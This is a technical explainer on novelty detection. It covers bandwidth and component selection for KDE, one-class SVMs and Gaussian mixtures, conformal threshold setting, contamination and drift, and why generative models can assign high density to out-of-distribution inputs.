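The Gaussian's model size grows by about 10 bytes per training point, even though the number of parameters in a Gaussian does not depend on the number of training points. This growth matches the records that scikit-learn's implementation keeps from fitting, which are a distance and two yes-or-no flags for each point. Scoring does not use these records. With 41 features, the mean and a full covariance matrix would take up about 14 kB in double precision, so saving only those would give a smaller model than the SVM trained on 100,000 points.

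## How are the settings and the threshold chosen without examples of novelty?

Developers usually choose a classifier's settings by cross-validation. They fit the classifier to part of the labelled data, count its errors on the rest, and keep the settings with the fewest errors. With only ordinary data, developers of a novelty detector can count false alarms but not missed novelties, so they either choose the settings that best describe the ordinary data or create artificial novel inputs to test against.

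### The bandwidth of KDE

The quickest rules assume that the data are roughly Gaussian and calculate the bandwidth from their spread. SciPy's *gaussian_kde*, a function in a widely used Python library, gives every bump the covariance of the whole dataset, shrunk by the square of a factor. The default factor is Scott's rule, and Silverman's rule is an option:

$$\text{Scott: } n^{-1/(d+4)}, \qquad \text{Silverman: } \left(\frac{n(d+2)}{4}\right)^{-1/(d+4)}.$$

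In one dimension, Silverman also proposed a rule that copes better with stray points:

$$h = 0.9\,\min\!\left(\sigma,\ \frac{\text{IQR}}{1.34}\right) n^{-1/5}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and IQR is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data. The two terms in the brackets are nearly equal for a Gaussian, but a few distant points inflate $\sigma$ much more than the IQR. *A One-Class Classification Decision Tree Based on Kernel Density Estimation* (Itani, Lecron and Fortemps, 2018) uses this rule because its method estimates many densities in succession, and cross-validating each bandwidth would take too long.

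Cross-validation is possible here because a density can be judged by how well it predicts held-out ordinary data. The leave-one-out likelihood scores each training point using the bumps on all the others:

$$\text{CV}(h) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log \hat p_{-i}(x_i),$$

where $\hat p_{-i}$ is the estimate without point $i$. The best $h$ is the one with the highest value. Leaving the point out is essential, because otherwise its own bump would make the likelihood grow without limit as $h$ shrinks. Marques and colleagues trace this use of maximum likelihood to a 1976 paper by Duin.

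On the training points 1, 2, 3 and 7, the rules disagree by a factor of almost three:

| Rule | Bandwidth | Which scores as more novel? |
|---|---|---|
| Silverman, one-dimensional | 1.1 | the empty gap at 5 |
| Scott | 2.0 | the training point at 7 |
| Silverman, general | 2.1 | the training point at 7 |
| Leave-one-out likelihood | 3.0 | the training point at 7 |

The isolated point at 7 accounts for most of the disagreement. With a narrow bandwidth, the other three points give it almost no density, and the logarithm turns this into a large penalty. Without the point at 7, the leave-one-out bandwidth falls from 3.0 to about 1.25. A few stray points in a larger dataset can have the same effect, so it is worth checking whether the chosen bandwidth changes much when the most isolated points are removed.

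The Gaussian rules also tend to oversmooth data with several peaks, according to SciPy's documentation. For example, 1,000 points in two equal clusters with means of −5 and 5 and standard deviations of 1 have an overall standard deviation of 5.1, so Scott's rule gives a bandwidth of 1.28. Applied to each cluster separately, it would give 0.29. Estimating $\sigma$ from the IQR, as if the data were Gaussian, would make the bandwidth even larger, because the IQR spans the gap between the clusters.

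Oversmoothing does less harm to detection than to the density estimate. In this example, the estimated density at 0 is about 1.8% of its peak value, while the true figure is below 0.001%. But a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary inputs would be at about 28% of the peak, so the detector still flags an input at 0. The harm is greater when clusters have different widths, because a single bandwidth blurs the narrow ones far more than the wide ones.

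In many dimensions, Scott's factor is almost 1. With 10,000 embeddings of 768 dimensions it is 0.988, so each bump is nearly as wide as the dataset. KDE with this default rule still behaves much like a nearest-neighbour detector, rather than oversmoothing severely, because typical distances also grow with the number of dimensions. If the embeddings are Gaussian and rescaled to unit variance in every direction, two of them are typically about 39 units apart. The exponentials then differ by many orders of magnitude, and the nearest training point usually supplies most of the sum.

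### ν and the kernel width

The one-class SVM has no likelihood to maximise, and according to the scikit-learn documentation, there is no exact formula for its bandwidth. Users generally set the bandwidth from the distances between training points or keep the library default.

scikit-learn's *OneClassSVM* writes the Gaussian kernel as $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$, so $\gamma = 1/(2h^2)$. Its default is $\gamma = 1/(dv)$, where $v$ is the variance of all the numbers in the data table taken together. If every feature has mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared distance between two points is $2d$, and the similarity at that distance is $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, whatever the number of dimensions. The default thus avoids the problem of a fixed bandwidth that becomes too narrow as dimensions are added.

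This only works if the features have similar means and variances. Suppose two features both have a variance of 1, but one has a mean of 0 and the other a mean of 100. Pooling their values gives $v = 2{,}501$, so two typical points have a similarity of 0.9992, barely below the 1 that identical points would have. Standardising the features first removes the problem.

The median rule sets $h$ to the median distance between training points, which makes the similarity at that distance $e^{-1/2}$, or 0.61. When the data have many dimensions, most distances are close to the median, so this bandwidth is about twice the default. Neither rule accounts for clusters. If most pairs of points lie in different clusters, the median is a distance between clusters, and the bandwidth may be far too wide for the structure inside them.

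The choice of $\nu$ looks easier, because it limits the share of training points outside the boundary. A developer who trusts the data might set it to 0.01 or 0.05. The default in scikit-learn is 0.5, which can leave up to half the training data outside. Keeping both this default and the built-in boundary is likely to cause many false alarms.

The two settings interact because $\nu$ limits how many training points fall outside the boundary, while the bandwidth determines its shape. A very narrow kernel makes all the weights nearly equal, so $f$ and $\rho$ are both about $1/n$ at every training point. At a new input, $f$ is almost always lower, so the detector flags nearly every new ordinary input even though it meets the limit set by $\nu$ on the training data. Lowering $\nu$ does not help.

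With a very wide kernel, the boundary is close to a ball in the input space. If the data form two clusters, the ball also covers the gap between them. Raising $\nu$ shrinks the ball by leaving out points at the edges, but it does not exclude the gap. A search over $\nu$ can therefore give different results at different bandwidths.

Developers can use held-out ordinary data to detect a kernel that is too narrow. If $\nu$ is 0.05 and the boundary rejects 30% of held-out inputs, the detector has fitted the individual training points too closely. Developers can widen the kernel until the rejection rate is close to $\nu$. They need a stopping rule like this because a kernel that is too wide may show no problem on ordinary data.

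### The number and shape of Gaussian components

More components almost always fit the training data better, so the training likelihood alone cannot determine how many to use. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each parameter:

$$\text{BIC} = p\log n - 2\log L,$$

where $L$ is the maximised likelihood and $p$ is the number of free parameters. Lower is better. For the two clusters at −5 and 5 with 1,000 points, the expected results are:

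| Components | Parameters | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3,048 | 6,110 |
| 2 | 5 | −2,112 | 4,259 |

A third component would add three parameters and 20.7 to the penalty, so it would have to raise the log-likelihood by more than 10.4 to be worthwhile. On data that really have two Gaussian clusters, the increase would normally be smaller than that.

scikit-learn's *Gaussian Mixture Model Selection* uses BIC to choose the covariance type and the number of components together. The example data came from two components, and the lowest BIC, 1,046.8, belonged to the model with two full covariances. With three components it was 1,084.0, and with four 1,114.5. Scikit-learn prefers BIC to the related Akaike criterion (AIC) here because BIC is better suited to finding the true model among the candidates. AIC charges 2 per parameter instead of $\log n$, so it tends to keep more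 components.

The covariance type matters because it determines how much a new component must improve the fit before BIC favours adding it. With 10,000 points in 1,024 dimensions, another full-covariance component must raise the average log-density by 242. No realistic distance between two cluster centres could produce that gain alone, so the clusters would also need very different spreads in many directions. A diagonal component needs a gain of only 0.94, and one that shares a tied covariance needs 0.47. On the same data, BIC can therefore favour a single component among full-covariance models and several among tied ones.

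Regularisation has to come before BIC, because BIC assumes that the likelihood has a sensible maximum, which fails when a component collapses. For the points 1, 2, 3 and 7, with scikit-learn's default constant of 0.000001 added to each variance, the BIC is 20.7 for one Gaussian and 6.8 for a mixture with a component collapsed onto 7. BIC therefore strongly favours the mixture, which is useless as a detector. With 0.25 added instead, the figures are 20.7 and 19.3, close to a tie. Developers can choose the constant by the likelihood of held-out ordinary data, because collapsing onto one training point does not raise that likelihood.

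All of these rules leave some choices to the user:

| Detector | Settings | Library defaults |
|---|---|---|
| KDE | bandwidth | Scott's rule (SciPy) |
| One-class SVM | $\nu$ and kernel width | 0.5 and $\gamma = 1/(dv)$ (scikit-learn) |
| GMM | number of components, covariance type, variance constant and number of starts | 1, full, 0.000001 and 1 (scikit-learn) |

The GMM has the most settings, but it defaults to one component. That makes it a single Gaussian, so the starting guess and the number of starts don't matter. Every detector also needs a choice of features, a way of scaling them and a threshold.

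### What tuning without novel examples costs

Marques and colleagues measured how much accuracy detection methods lose when no novel examples are available for tuning. They compared 14 methods, seven designed to learn from one class and seven adapted from outlier detection. Their 50 datasets were mostly small tables of measurements, including medical records, handwritten digits and vehicle shapes. In the main test, they treated one class at a time as ordinary and the others as novel, which produced 200 detection problems.

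They tried mixtures of 1 to 25 components and 25 bandwidths for each kernel method. As a best case, they chose the settings by cross-validation with real novel examples. They then compared this with three ways of choosing settings from ordinary data alone:

- **Uniform objects:** draw 100,000 artificial points evenly from a ball around the training data, and count how many the detector accepts. Fewer means a smaller region.
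- **Perturbation:** add random noise to the ordinary points and treat the results as novel.
- **Self-adaptive data shifting (SDS):** find the points at the edge of the data and push them outwards, in the direction in which the density falls, to make artificial novelties. Push all the points inwards to make artificial ordinary inputs.

The average AUROC on held-out data was:

| Detector | Real novel examples | SDS | Perturbation | Uniform objects |
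|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMM | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| SVDD | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| KDE | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

SVDD stands in here for the one-class SVM because the two are equivalent with a Gaussian kernel. With SDS, all three detectors lost only 0.02. With the other methods, the GMM still lost no more than 0.02, but SVDD lost 0.06 or 0.07. The selection rule alone can therefore favour one detector in a comparison, and this may have affected the one-class SVM in the synthetic-domain test discussed under accuracy.

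Uniform objects work poorly in many dimensions because almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface. Suppose the ordinary data fill a ball with half the radius of the one being sampled. In 10 dimensions, about 98 of the 100,000 uniform objects fall inside it. In 20 dimensions the expected number is 0.1, so detectors that accept very different regions can all appear perfect. On the study's ball-bearing data, which have 32 features, SVDD's AUROC dropped from 0.97 to 0.73 with uniform objects but stayed at 0.97 with SDS.

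KDE's average may be misleading because its AUROC was exactly 0.50 on four datasets, with 278, 649, 856 and 1,908 features, however its bandwidth was chosen. Tiny densities may have been rounded to zero, as described earlier, which would leave all the scores tied. Computing in logarithms would have avoided this. Without those four datasets, the averages with real novel examples are 0.87 for the GMM, 0.85 for SVDD and 0.84 for KDE.

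Detectors that ranked inputs well did not always have a good built-in boundary. Marques and colleagues measured the correlation between each detector's yes-or-no decisions and the true labels. SVDD was among the best methods by AUROC but one of the two worst on this measure. Its poor decisions may also explain why it was hard to tune, because the selection methods evaluate a detector's decisions, not its ranking. It is safer to use the detector's score and set the threshold separately.

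### Setting the threshold from ordinary scores

The simplest method uses ordinary inputs that played no part in fitting the detector or choosing its settings. Score $m$ of them and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To flag at most a share $\alpha$ of new ordinary inputs, use the score at position

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(m+1)\rceil$$

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 held-out scores and a 1% false-alarm rate, $0.99 \times 1{,}001 = 990.99$, so the threshold is the 991st smallest score.

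This is a form of split conformal prediction, and its guarantee holds even if the detector is poor. It requires only that the new ordinary input and the held-out ones be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 991st smallest held-out score in 10 of them, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/1,001, just under 1%. If the threshold were the 990th score, the chance would be 11/1,001, just over 1%. Ties can only reduce the chance.

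The guarantee holds on average over possible held-out samples. With 1,000 scores, the rate for a particular sample has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, and 95% of samples give a rate between roughly 0.5% and 1.7%. With 10,000 scores, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 points. A 1% rate requires at least 99 scores, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

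The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that scores inputs at random would also have a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it would catch only 1% of novel inputs.

When novel inputs are rare, most alerts are still false even if the false-alarm rate falls from the 5% in the earlier example to 1%. Among a million inputs of which 1,000 are novel, a detector that flags 95% of the novel inputs and 1% of the others gives 950 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve is correct. At one minute per alert, checking them all would take 182 hours.

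For half the alerts to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.095%. Raising the threshold that far would usually reduce detection, and calibrating it would require more than 1,000 ordinary scores at minimum. It often makes sense to choose $\alpha$ based on how many alerts people can check. If they can check 1,000 false alerts per million inputs, $\alpha$ should be about 0.1%.

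### Contaminated data and drift

Novel inputs hidden in the training data make similar inputs look ordinary. KDE places a bump on each of them, and a mixture may give them a component of their own. They also inflate the variance of a single Gaussian. If 1% of the points in a one-dimensional standard Gaussian sample are replaced by points at 10, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.41. A robust estimate, such as the Elliptic Envelope mentioned earlier, avoids much of this inflation. The scikit-learn documentation describes the one-class SVM as sensitive to outliers and recommends tuning $\nu$ to handle them, which again requires some idea of how many there are.

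Contamination in the held-out scores raises the threshold directly. Suppose the detector is perfect, scoring every novel input above every ordinary one, and the threshold is the 991st of 1,000 scores, as before. The table shows what happens when some of those 1,000 inputs are novel and later novel inputs resemble them.

| Novel inputs among the 1,000 | False alarms | Later novelties caught |
|---|---|---|
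| 0 | 1.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 91% |
| 20 | 0% | 48% |
| 50 | 0% | 20% |

Contamination below the chosen false-alarm rate does little harm in this example. Above that rate, detection falls quickly, and the shortage of alerts may be mistaken for a shortage of novel inputs. The few dozen highest-scoring held-out inputs are therefore worth inspecting before the threshold is set. If they were ordinary, deleting their scores without inspection would lower the threshold too far.

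Drift usually has the opposite effect. As ordinary inputs gradually become less like the training data, their scores rise and more of them exceed a fixed threshold. If ordinary scores follow a Gaussian and the threshold starts at a 1% false-alarm rate, the rate increases to 3.4% when the mean rises by half a standard deviation and to 9.2% when it rises by one. The conformal guarantee no longer applies, because the new inputs and the held-out ones are not exchangeable.

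Developers can watch for this by comparing recent scores with a fixed reference sample. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor of this kind on classifiers that detect unsafe prompts. The monitor calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of scores. In 86.8% of runs, it raised an alarm after a shift and raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 inputs, the alarm came on average about 40 inputs after the shift.

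These shifts were probably easier to detect than slow drift, since most of the new inputs were harmful prompts and the reference sample was harmless. On mixed production traffic, the monitor's false alarms rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated it on similar traffic.

Another response to drift is to reweight the old calibration scores, giving more weight to those whose inputs resemble the new traffic. Leong estimated the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish old embeddings from new ones. For three of the four safety classifiers, this classifier separated the old and new embeddings perfectly, so every old score got the minimum weight and none counted more than another. On the one type of shift tested this way, reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised coverage, the share of inputs whose predicted set of labels included the correct one, by 20.5 percentage points for one safety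 classifier and 33 for another.

The more direct response is to collect new ordinary inputs and set the threshold again. But scores can change because ordinary inputs have drifted or because novel inputs have surged, and developers may not be able to tell which from the scores alone. If they recalibrate on unlabelled recent traffic during a surge, they contaminate the held-out sample, as in the table above, so someone has to look at a sample of the recent inputs first.

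## Why can a novel input receive a high density?

A novel input can receive a high density even when the detector estimates the density perfectly. In many dimensions, the densest region may contain hardly any samples, so an input there would be unusual. Density also depends on the coordinates that describe the inputs, and an embedding may omit the features that make an input novel.

### The typical set

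The density of a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions is highest at the mean and falls with the distance $r$ from it, in proportion to $e^{-r^2/2}$. The volume available at distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^{d-1}$. Multiplying the two gives the density of the distance itself:

$$p(r) \propto r^{d-1}\,e^{-r^2/2}.$$

For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, the density of a sample's distance $r$ from the mean peaks at $r = \sqrt{d-1}$. When $d$ is large, the standard deviation of this distance is about 0.7. With 1,024 dimensions, samples therefore lie about 32 from the mean, give or take 0.7. Practically none fall near the mean, although the Gaussian's density there is about $10^{222}$ times as high as at a typical sample.

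The typical set is the region where nearly all samples fall. Formally, it contains the inputs whose $-\log p(x)$ is within a margin $\epsilon$ of its average, the entropy. For a Gaussian this condition becomes

$$\tfrac12\left|D^2(x) - d\right| \le \epsilon,$$

where $D(x)$ is the Mahalanobis distance, so the typical set is a thin shell around the mean.

A one-sided test flags only large distances, while a two-sided test also flags small ones. Suppose each test wrongly flags 5% of ordinary inputs in 1,024 dimensions, with the two-sided test's errors split equally between small and large distances. The one-sided test then flags squared distances above 1,100, and the two-sided test flags those below 937 or above 1,115.

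| Input | Squared distance | $-\log p(x)$ | One-sided test | Two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mean | 0 | 941 | accepts | flags |
| A typical sample | 1,024 | 1,453 | accepts | accepts |
| A point 35 from the mean | 1,225 | 1,553 | flags | flags |

KDE and the one-class SVM also accept the mean. The mean is a distance of about 32 from every training point, whereas an ordinary new input is about 45 away. With scikit-learn's default kernel width, the similarities at those distances are 0.37 and 0.14, so the mean has a larger sum of similarities to the training points.

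Few real inputs land exactly on the mean, but novel inputs tend to fall inside the shell if they vary even slightly less than ordinary ones. Suppose they follow a Gaussian with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1. Their squared distances from the mean then average 829, and the one-sided score has an AUROC below 0.001. The two-sided test flags 99.8% of these inputs.

If novel inputs are spread evenly, the one-sided test catches more of them than the two-sided test. As explained earlier, the smallest region that holds a given share of ordinary inputs is a level set of the density. Here that region is a ball that includes the mean, and the one-sided test accepts it. The two-sided test accepts a shell with about 1,000 times the ball's volume, because the shell extends slightly further out and nearly all the volume is at the outer edge. The two-sided test is worth using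 if some novel inputs cluster near the mean.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, make a related objection. If a coin has a 75% chance of heads, typical long sequences of tosses are about 75% heads. The typical set therefore leaves out the all-heads sequence, even though it is the most probable one. Replacing a typical sequence with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. Small size and high probability are therefore not enough to explain why a detector should use the typical set rather than another set.

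### High densities for the wrong images

Deep generative models are neural networks that learn a distribution and can produce new samples from it. Many can also compute or approximate the density of any input. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained one such model, Glow, on one set of images and tested it on another. The table gives densities in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so lower figures mean higher densities.

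| Training images | Held-out images of the same kind | Novel images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

In both cases the novel images had higher densities than the ordinary ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value means the densities differ by a factor of about $10^{994}$. Images of a single flat colour had even higher densities, at 0.589 bits per value. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference, and two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images lower densities, so the effect did not occur in reverse.

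Part of the explanation is that the house numbers vary less. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but the total variance of SVHN's pixels is about 18% lower. Nalisnick and colleagues expanded the log-density to second order around a shared mean $x_0$. For novel data with covariance $\Sigma_q$ and training data with covariance $\Sigma_p$, the difference in average log-density is approximately

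$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left[\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_p)\right].$$

If the log-density curves downwards in every direction, data with less variance have a higher average log-density. For a simplified version of Glow, this predicts higher densities for SVHN whatever the model's parameters. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, did raise their densities. An 18% lower variance means a 9% lower standard deviation, which is close to the Gaussian example above.

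Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the effect by splitting the average log-density of novel data $q$ into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - H(q).$$

The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ measures how badly the model fits the novel data, and $H(q)$ is the entropy of those data. Simple, repetitive data have low entropy, which can outweigh a poor fit. In the Gaussian example, reducing the standard deviation to 0.9 lowers the entropy by 108 and raises the divergence by only 11, so the average novelty score falls by 97.

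*Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) also found that a model trained on CIFAR-10 to predict each pixel from the preceding ones made smaller errors on SVHN than on CIFAR-10 itself.

### Correcting the score

One response was to test for typicality. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) averaged $-\log p(x)$ over a batch and flagged the batch if the average was too far above or below the training average. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image SVHN batches, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. However, most deployed detectors have to classify inputs one at a time.

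Another response was to divide out whatever the density owes to background. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, noticed that in the clothing and digit images, density rose with the share of black pixels (a correlation of 0.85). They trained a second model on randomly altered images, so that it learned general background patterns but little about the objects, and scored each input by

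$$\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{background}}(x)}.$$

This raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits and from 0.095 to about 0.93 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of alteration using other novel images, but they also showed that simulated ones could be used instead.

Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied the classical detectors to statistics from a generative model. Their method, DoSE, calculates several statistics for each input, then fits KDE or a one-class SVM to those of the training data. DoSE treats an input as novel if its statistics are unusual, whether high or low. For Glow, they used the log-density and the two terms that add up to it, which are the log-density after Glow maps the image to a Gaussian and a correction for how much that mapping stretches the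 space.

They compared these methods on single images, using the same trained Glow models. The figures are AUROCs. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces.

| Ordinary → novel | Density | Typicality | Likelihood ratio | DoSE with KDE | DoSE with SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.064 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.819 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
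| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.323 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.520 | 0.569 | 0.571 |

Typicality did poorly on CelebA because the faces and the CIFAR-10 photographs had almost the same range of log-densities. The two terms in the log-density differed between the datasets, but the differences cancelled in the sum. DoSE avoided this by keeping the terms separate.

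The likelihood ratio did much worse here than in the original study. Morningstar and colleagues suggest that their type of model may not separate background from content as the original model did. They also fixed the amount of alteration in advance. The correction is hard to trust without novel examples to test it on, because it depends so much on the model and its settings.

None of the methods did much better than chance on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of different classes. The methods correct for differences in overall image statistics, and there are few such differences here.

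Later work tried other measures of typicality. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) describes one based on the gradient of the log-density and reports good performance on several benchmarks. For a standard Gaussian, the length of this gradient equals the distance from the mean, so it is zero at the mean and about 32 at a typical sample in 1,024 dimensions.

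### Were the models simply wrong?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the generative models estimated the density badly. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, even with unlimited samples, so its true density should be zero for images of house numbers. A detector with the correct density would then separate the two datasets perfectly.

A model can make such a large error and still generate good images. Their explanation is that the novel images may occupy a tiny part of the space. Suppose there are a million possible ordinary images, all equally likely, and 10,000 novel ones. A model that wrongly moves 1% of the probability to the novel images gives each of them a probability of $10^{-6}$, compared with $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$ for each ordinary image. Every novel image then ranks above every ordinary one, yet the average $-\log p$ of ordinary images rises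 only from 13.8155 to 13.8256, and 99% of generated images are still ordinary. With 100 novel images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to rank them all above the ordinary ones.

Maximum likelihood training therefore does little to correct the error, and a model that fits held-out ordinary data well can still make it. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model could learn to give specific novel images low densities while keeping high densities on ordinary ones. They argue that typicality tests work because they compensate for a known bias in the model.

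The argument assumes that the true density is zero for novel inputs, which nobody can test. Adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes their density positive everywhere. For the detectors in this comparison, the typical-set problem can also occur without estimation error, since the Gaussian example above used the exact density. Estimation error can make the problem worse, as with the collapsed mixture components described earlier.

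### Density depends on the coordinates

The earlier example of recording $x^2$ instead of $x$ showed that a change of coordinates can change which inputs have low density. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn this into a general argument. If we can convert one description of an object into another and back without losing anything, they say, an ideal detector should reach the same verdict on both. Densities do not meet this requirement. For an invertible change of coordinates $z = f(x)$,

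$$p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Stretching spreads the same probability over more volume, which lowers the density. For a standard Gaussian in one dimension, the density is 0.399 at 0 and 0.0044 at 3. If we stretch the axis by a factor of 100 near 0 and leave it unchanged near 3, the density at 0 falls to 0.0040, so a density detector ranks 0 as more novel than 3.

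Le Lan and Dinh prove that this can produce almost any ranking. Choose any continuous positive score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive minimum. For a positive density on a convex region, it is enough to replace the last coordinate with

$$z_d = \int_0^{x_d}\frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{d-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{d-1},t)}\,dt.$$

The stretching factor is then $p(x)/s(x)$, and dividing $p(x)$ by it gives $s(x)$ as the new density. They also show that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of an ordinary point and a novel point without changing the overall distribution. Testing for typicality does not help, because it uses the same densities.

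This argument is weaker against a detector fitted to fixed embeddings. The theorem proves that some other coordinates would reverse the ranking, but the embedding's own coordinates may still rank inputs well. Rotating all the embeddings or rescaling their features multiplies every true density by the same constant, so the ranking by true density doesn't change. A full-covariance Gaussian refitted after such a change also gives the same ranking as before. KDE or a one-class SVM with one bandwidth for every direction may rank inputs differently if the features are rescaled by different amounts.

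The theorem does rule out any general guarantee that low density in an embedding means novelty. Le Lan and Dinh explicitly include features learned separately from the detection task in their argument. Nonlinear changes to embeddings are also common in practice. For example, dividing each embedding by its length resolved much of the Mahalanobis detector's trouble on ImageNet, although this also discards the length and so is not a pure change of coordinates.

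A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because the stretching factor cancels. But the second density has to describe how novel inputs are distributed, which developers do not know. Using the plain density amounts to assuming that novel inputs are spread evenly, and the theorem shows that what counts as even depends on the coordinates. Whether a detector works on an embedding therefore depends on whether novel inputs fall in the embedding's sparse regions.

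### What the embedding leaves out

A detector cannot recover information that the embedding has discarded. If novel and ordinary inputs have the same distribution of embeddings, every score computed from the embedding alone has an AUROC of 0.5. This can happen with text when safe and unsafe prompts have overlapping embeddings.

A detector can also lose information that the embedding contains, because it reduces a vector to one number. Zhang and colleagues give an example that starts with samples from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and flips the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. The new samples occupy only half the plane, but each is as far from the mean as before, so their densities have the same distribution as the original ones and the AUROC is 0.5. A two-sided test fails for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues also prove, more generally,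 that no score for single inputs can beat chance against every possible kind of novel data.

The two kinds of loss are easy to confuse. Ren and colleagues fitted Gaussians to the last-layer features of classifiers and scored inputs by Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC was 0.942 for distinguishing clothing from handwritten digits, but only 0.525 for distinguishing DNA sequences of known classes of bacteria from those of newly discovered classes. Their likelihood ratio, which worked on the DNA sequences directly, reached 0.755. The classifier's features must still have contained some useful information that the Gaussians missed, because the highest class probability from the same kind of classifier, which is also computed from the last layer, reached 0.634. The low Mahalanobis result therefore doesn't show that the classifier had discarded what distinguished the new bacteria.

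The information an embedding keeps depends on how the network was trained. Morningstar and colleagues note that training on class labels may discard or highlight information useful for detection. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven detection methods on networks with random, untrained parameters. The methods detected images of new classes at around chance level, but still picked up certain kinds of blur and noise. Success on corrupted images is therefore weak evidence that an embedding can reveal a new class.

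### Does the problem persist in embeddings?

Deep generative models still have this problem. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that speech synthesis models gave high likelihoods to out-of-distribution samples. Measures based on how the model transforms each input detected mispronounced speech better than likelihood did. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) uses entropy to address the same failure. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) repeats the warning that even perfect density estimation cannot guarantee good anomaly detection.

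On recordings of brain activity, however, *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found generative methods substantially better than the alternatives. In two clinical prediction tasks, they were the only methods that protected against model failure. But generative methods can use more than likelihood to rank inputs, so this result does not show that a plain density threshold is reliable.

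The evidence for pretrained embeddings is more encouraging but less direct. Barkley and colleagues found that unmodified embeddings support accurate detection, which would be hard to explain if novel inputs routinely fell in the densest regions. The image models failed largely because of pixel statistics, so embeddings may also remove part of the original cause. *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) attributes earlier failures to the focus on pixels and applies typicality to embeddings that discard textures and backgrounds. But good average accuracy does not rule out that some kinds of novel input land near the centre.

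Developers can catch novel inputs that receive unusually high densities by adding a lower threshold on the novelty score. With 1,000 held-out ordinary scores, flagging anything below the 5th smallest or above the 996th keeps the expected false-alarm rate at 10/1,001, the same as the one-sided rule described earlier. The upper threshold is then slightly higher, so the detector misses a few more of the novel inputs with low densities.

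## Which detector is most accurate on the same data?

On the same data, the GMM is usually the most accurate detector or very close to it. KDE beats the one-class SVM in some studies and loses to it in others, depending on the shape of the ordinary data, the number of dimensions and, in at least one comparison, the rule used to choose the settings.

### Four measures for each image

In Forte, Ganguly and colleagues ran all three detectors on the same images. Forte first reduces each image's embedding to four numbers that describe the image's position among its nearest neighbours, then fits the detectors to those numbers.

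The method compares a reference set of $m$ ordinary images with a batch of $n$ test images. It draws a ball around each image in the embedding space, with a radius equal to the distance to that image's $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same set, whether reference or test.

| Measure | Value for a test image | Balls used |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the image lies inside at least one reference ball, otherwise 0 | reference images' |
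| Density | the number of reference balls that contain the image, divided by $km$ | reference images' |
| Recall | the share of reference images inside the test image's own ball | test image's |
| Coverage | 1 if the nearest reference image lies inside the test image's own ball, otherwise 0 | test image's |

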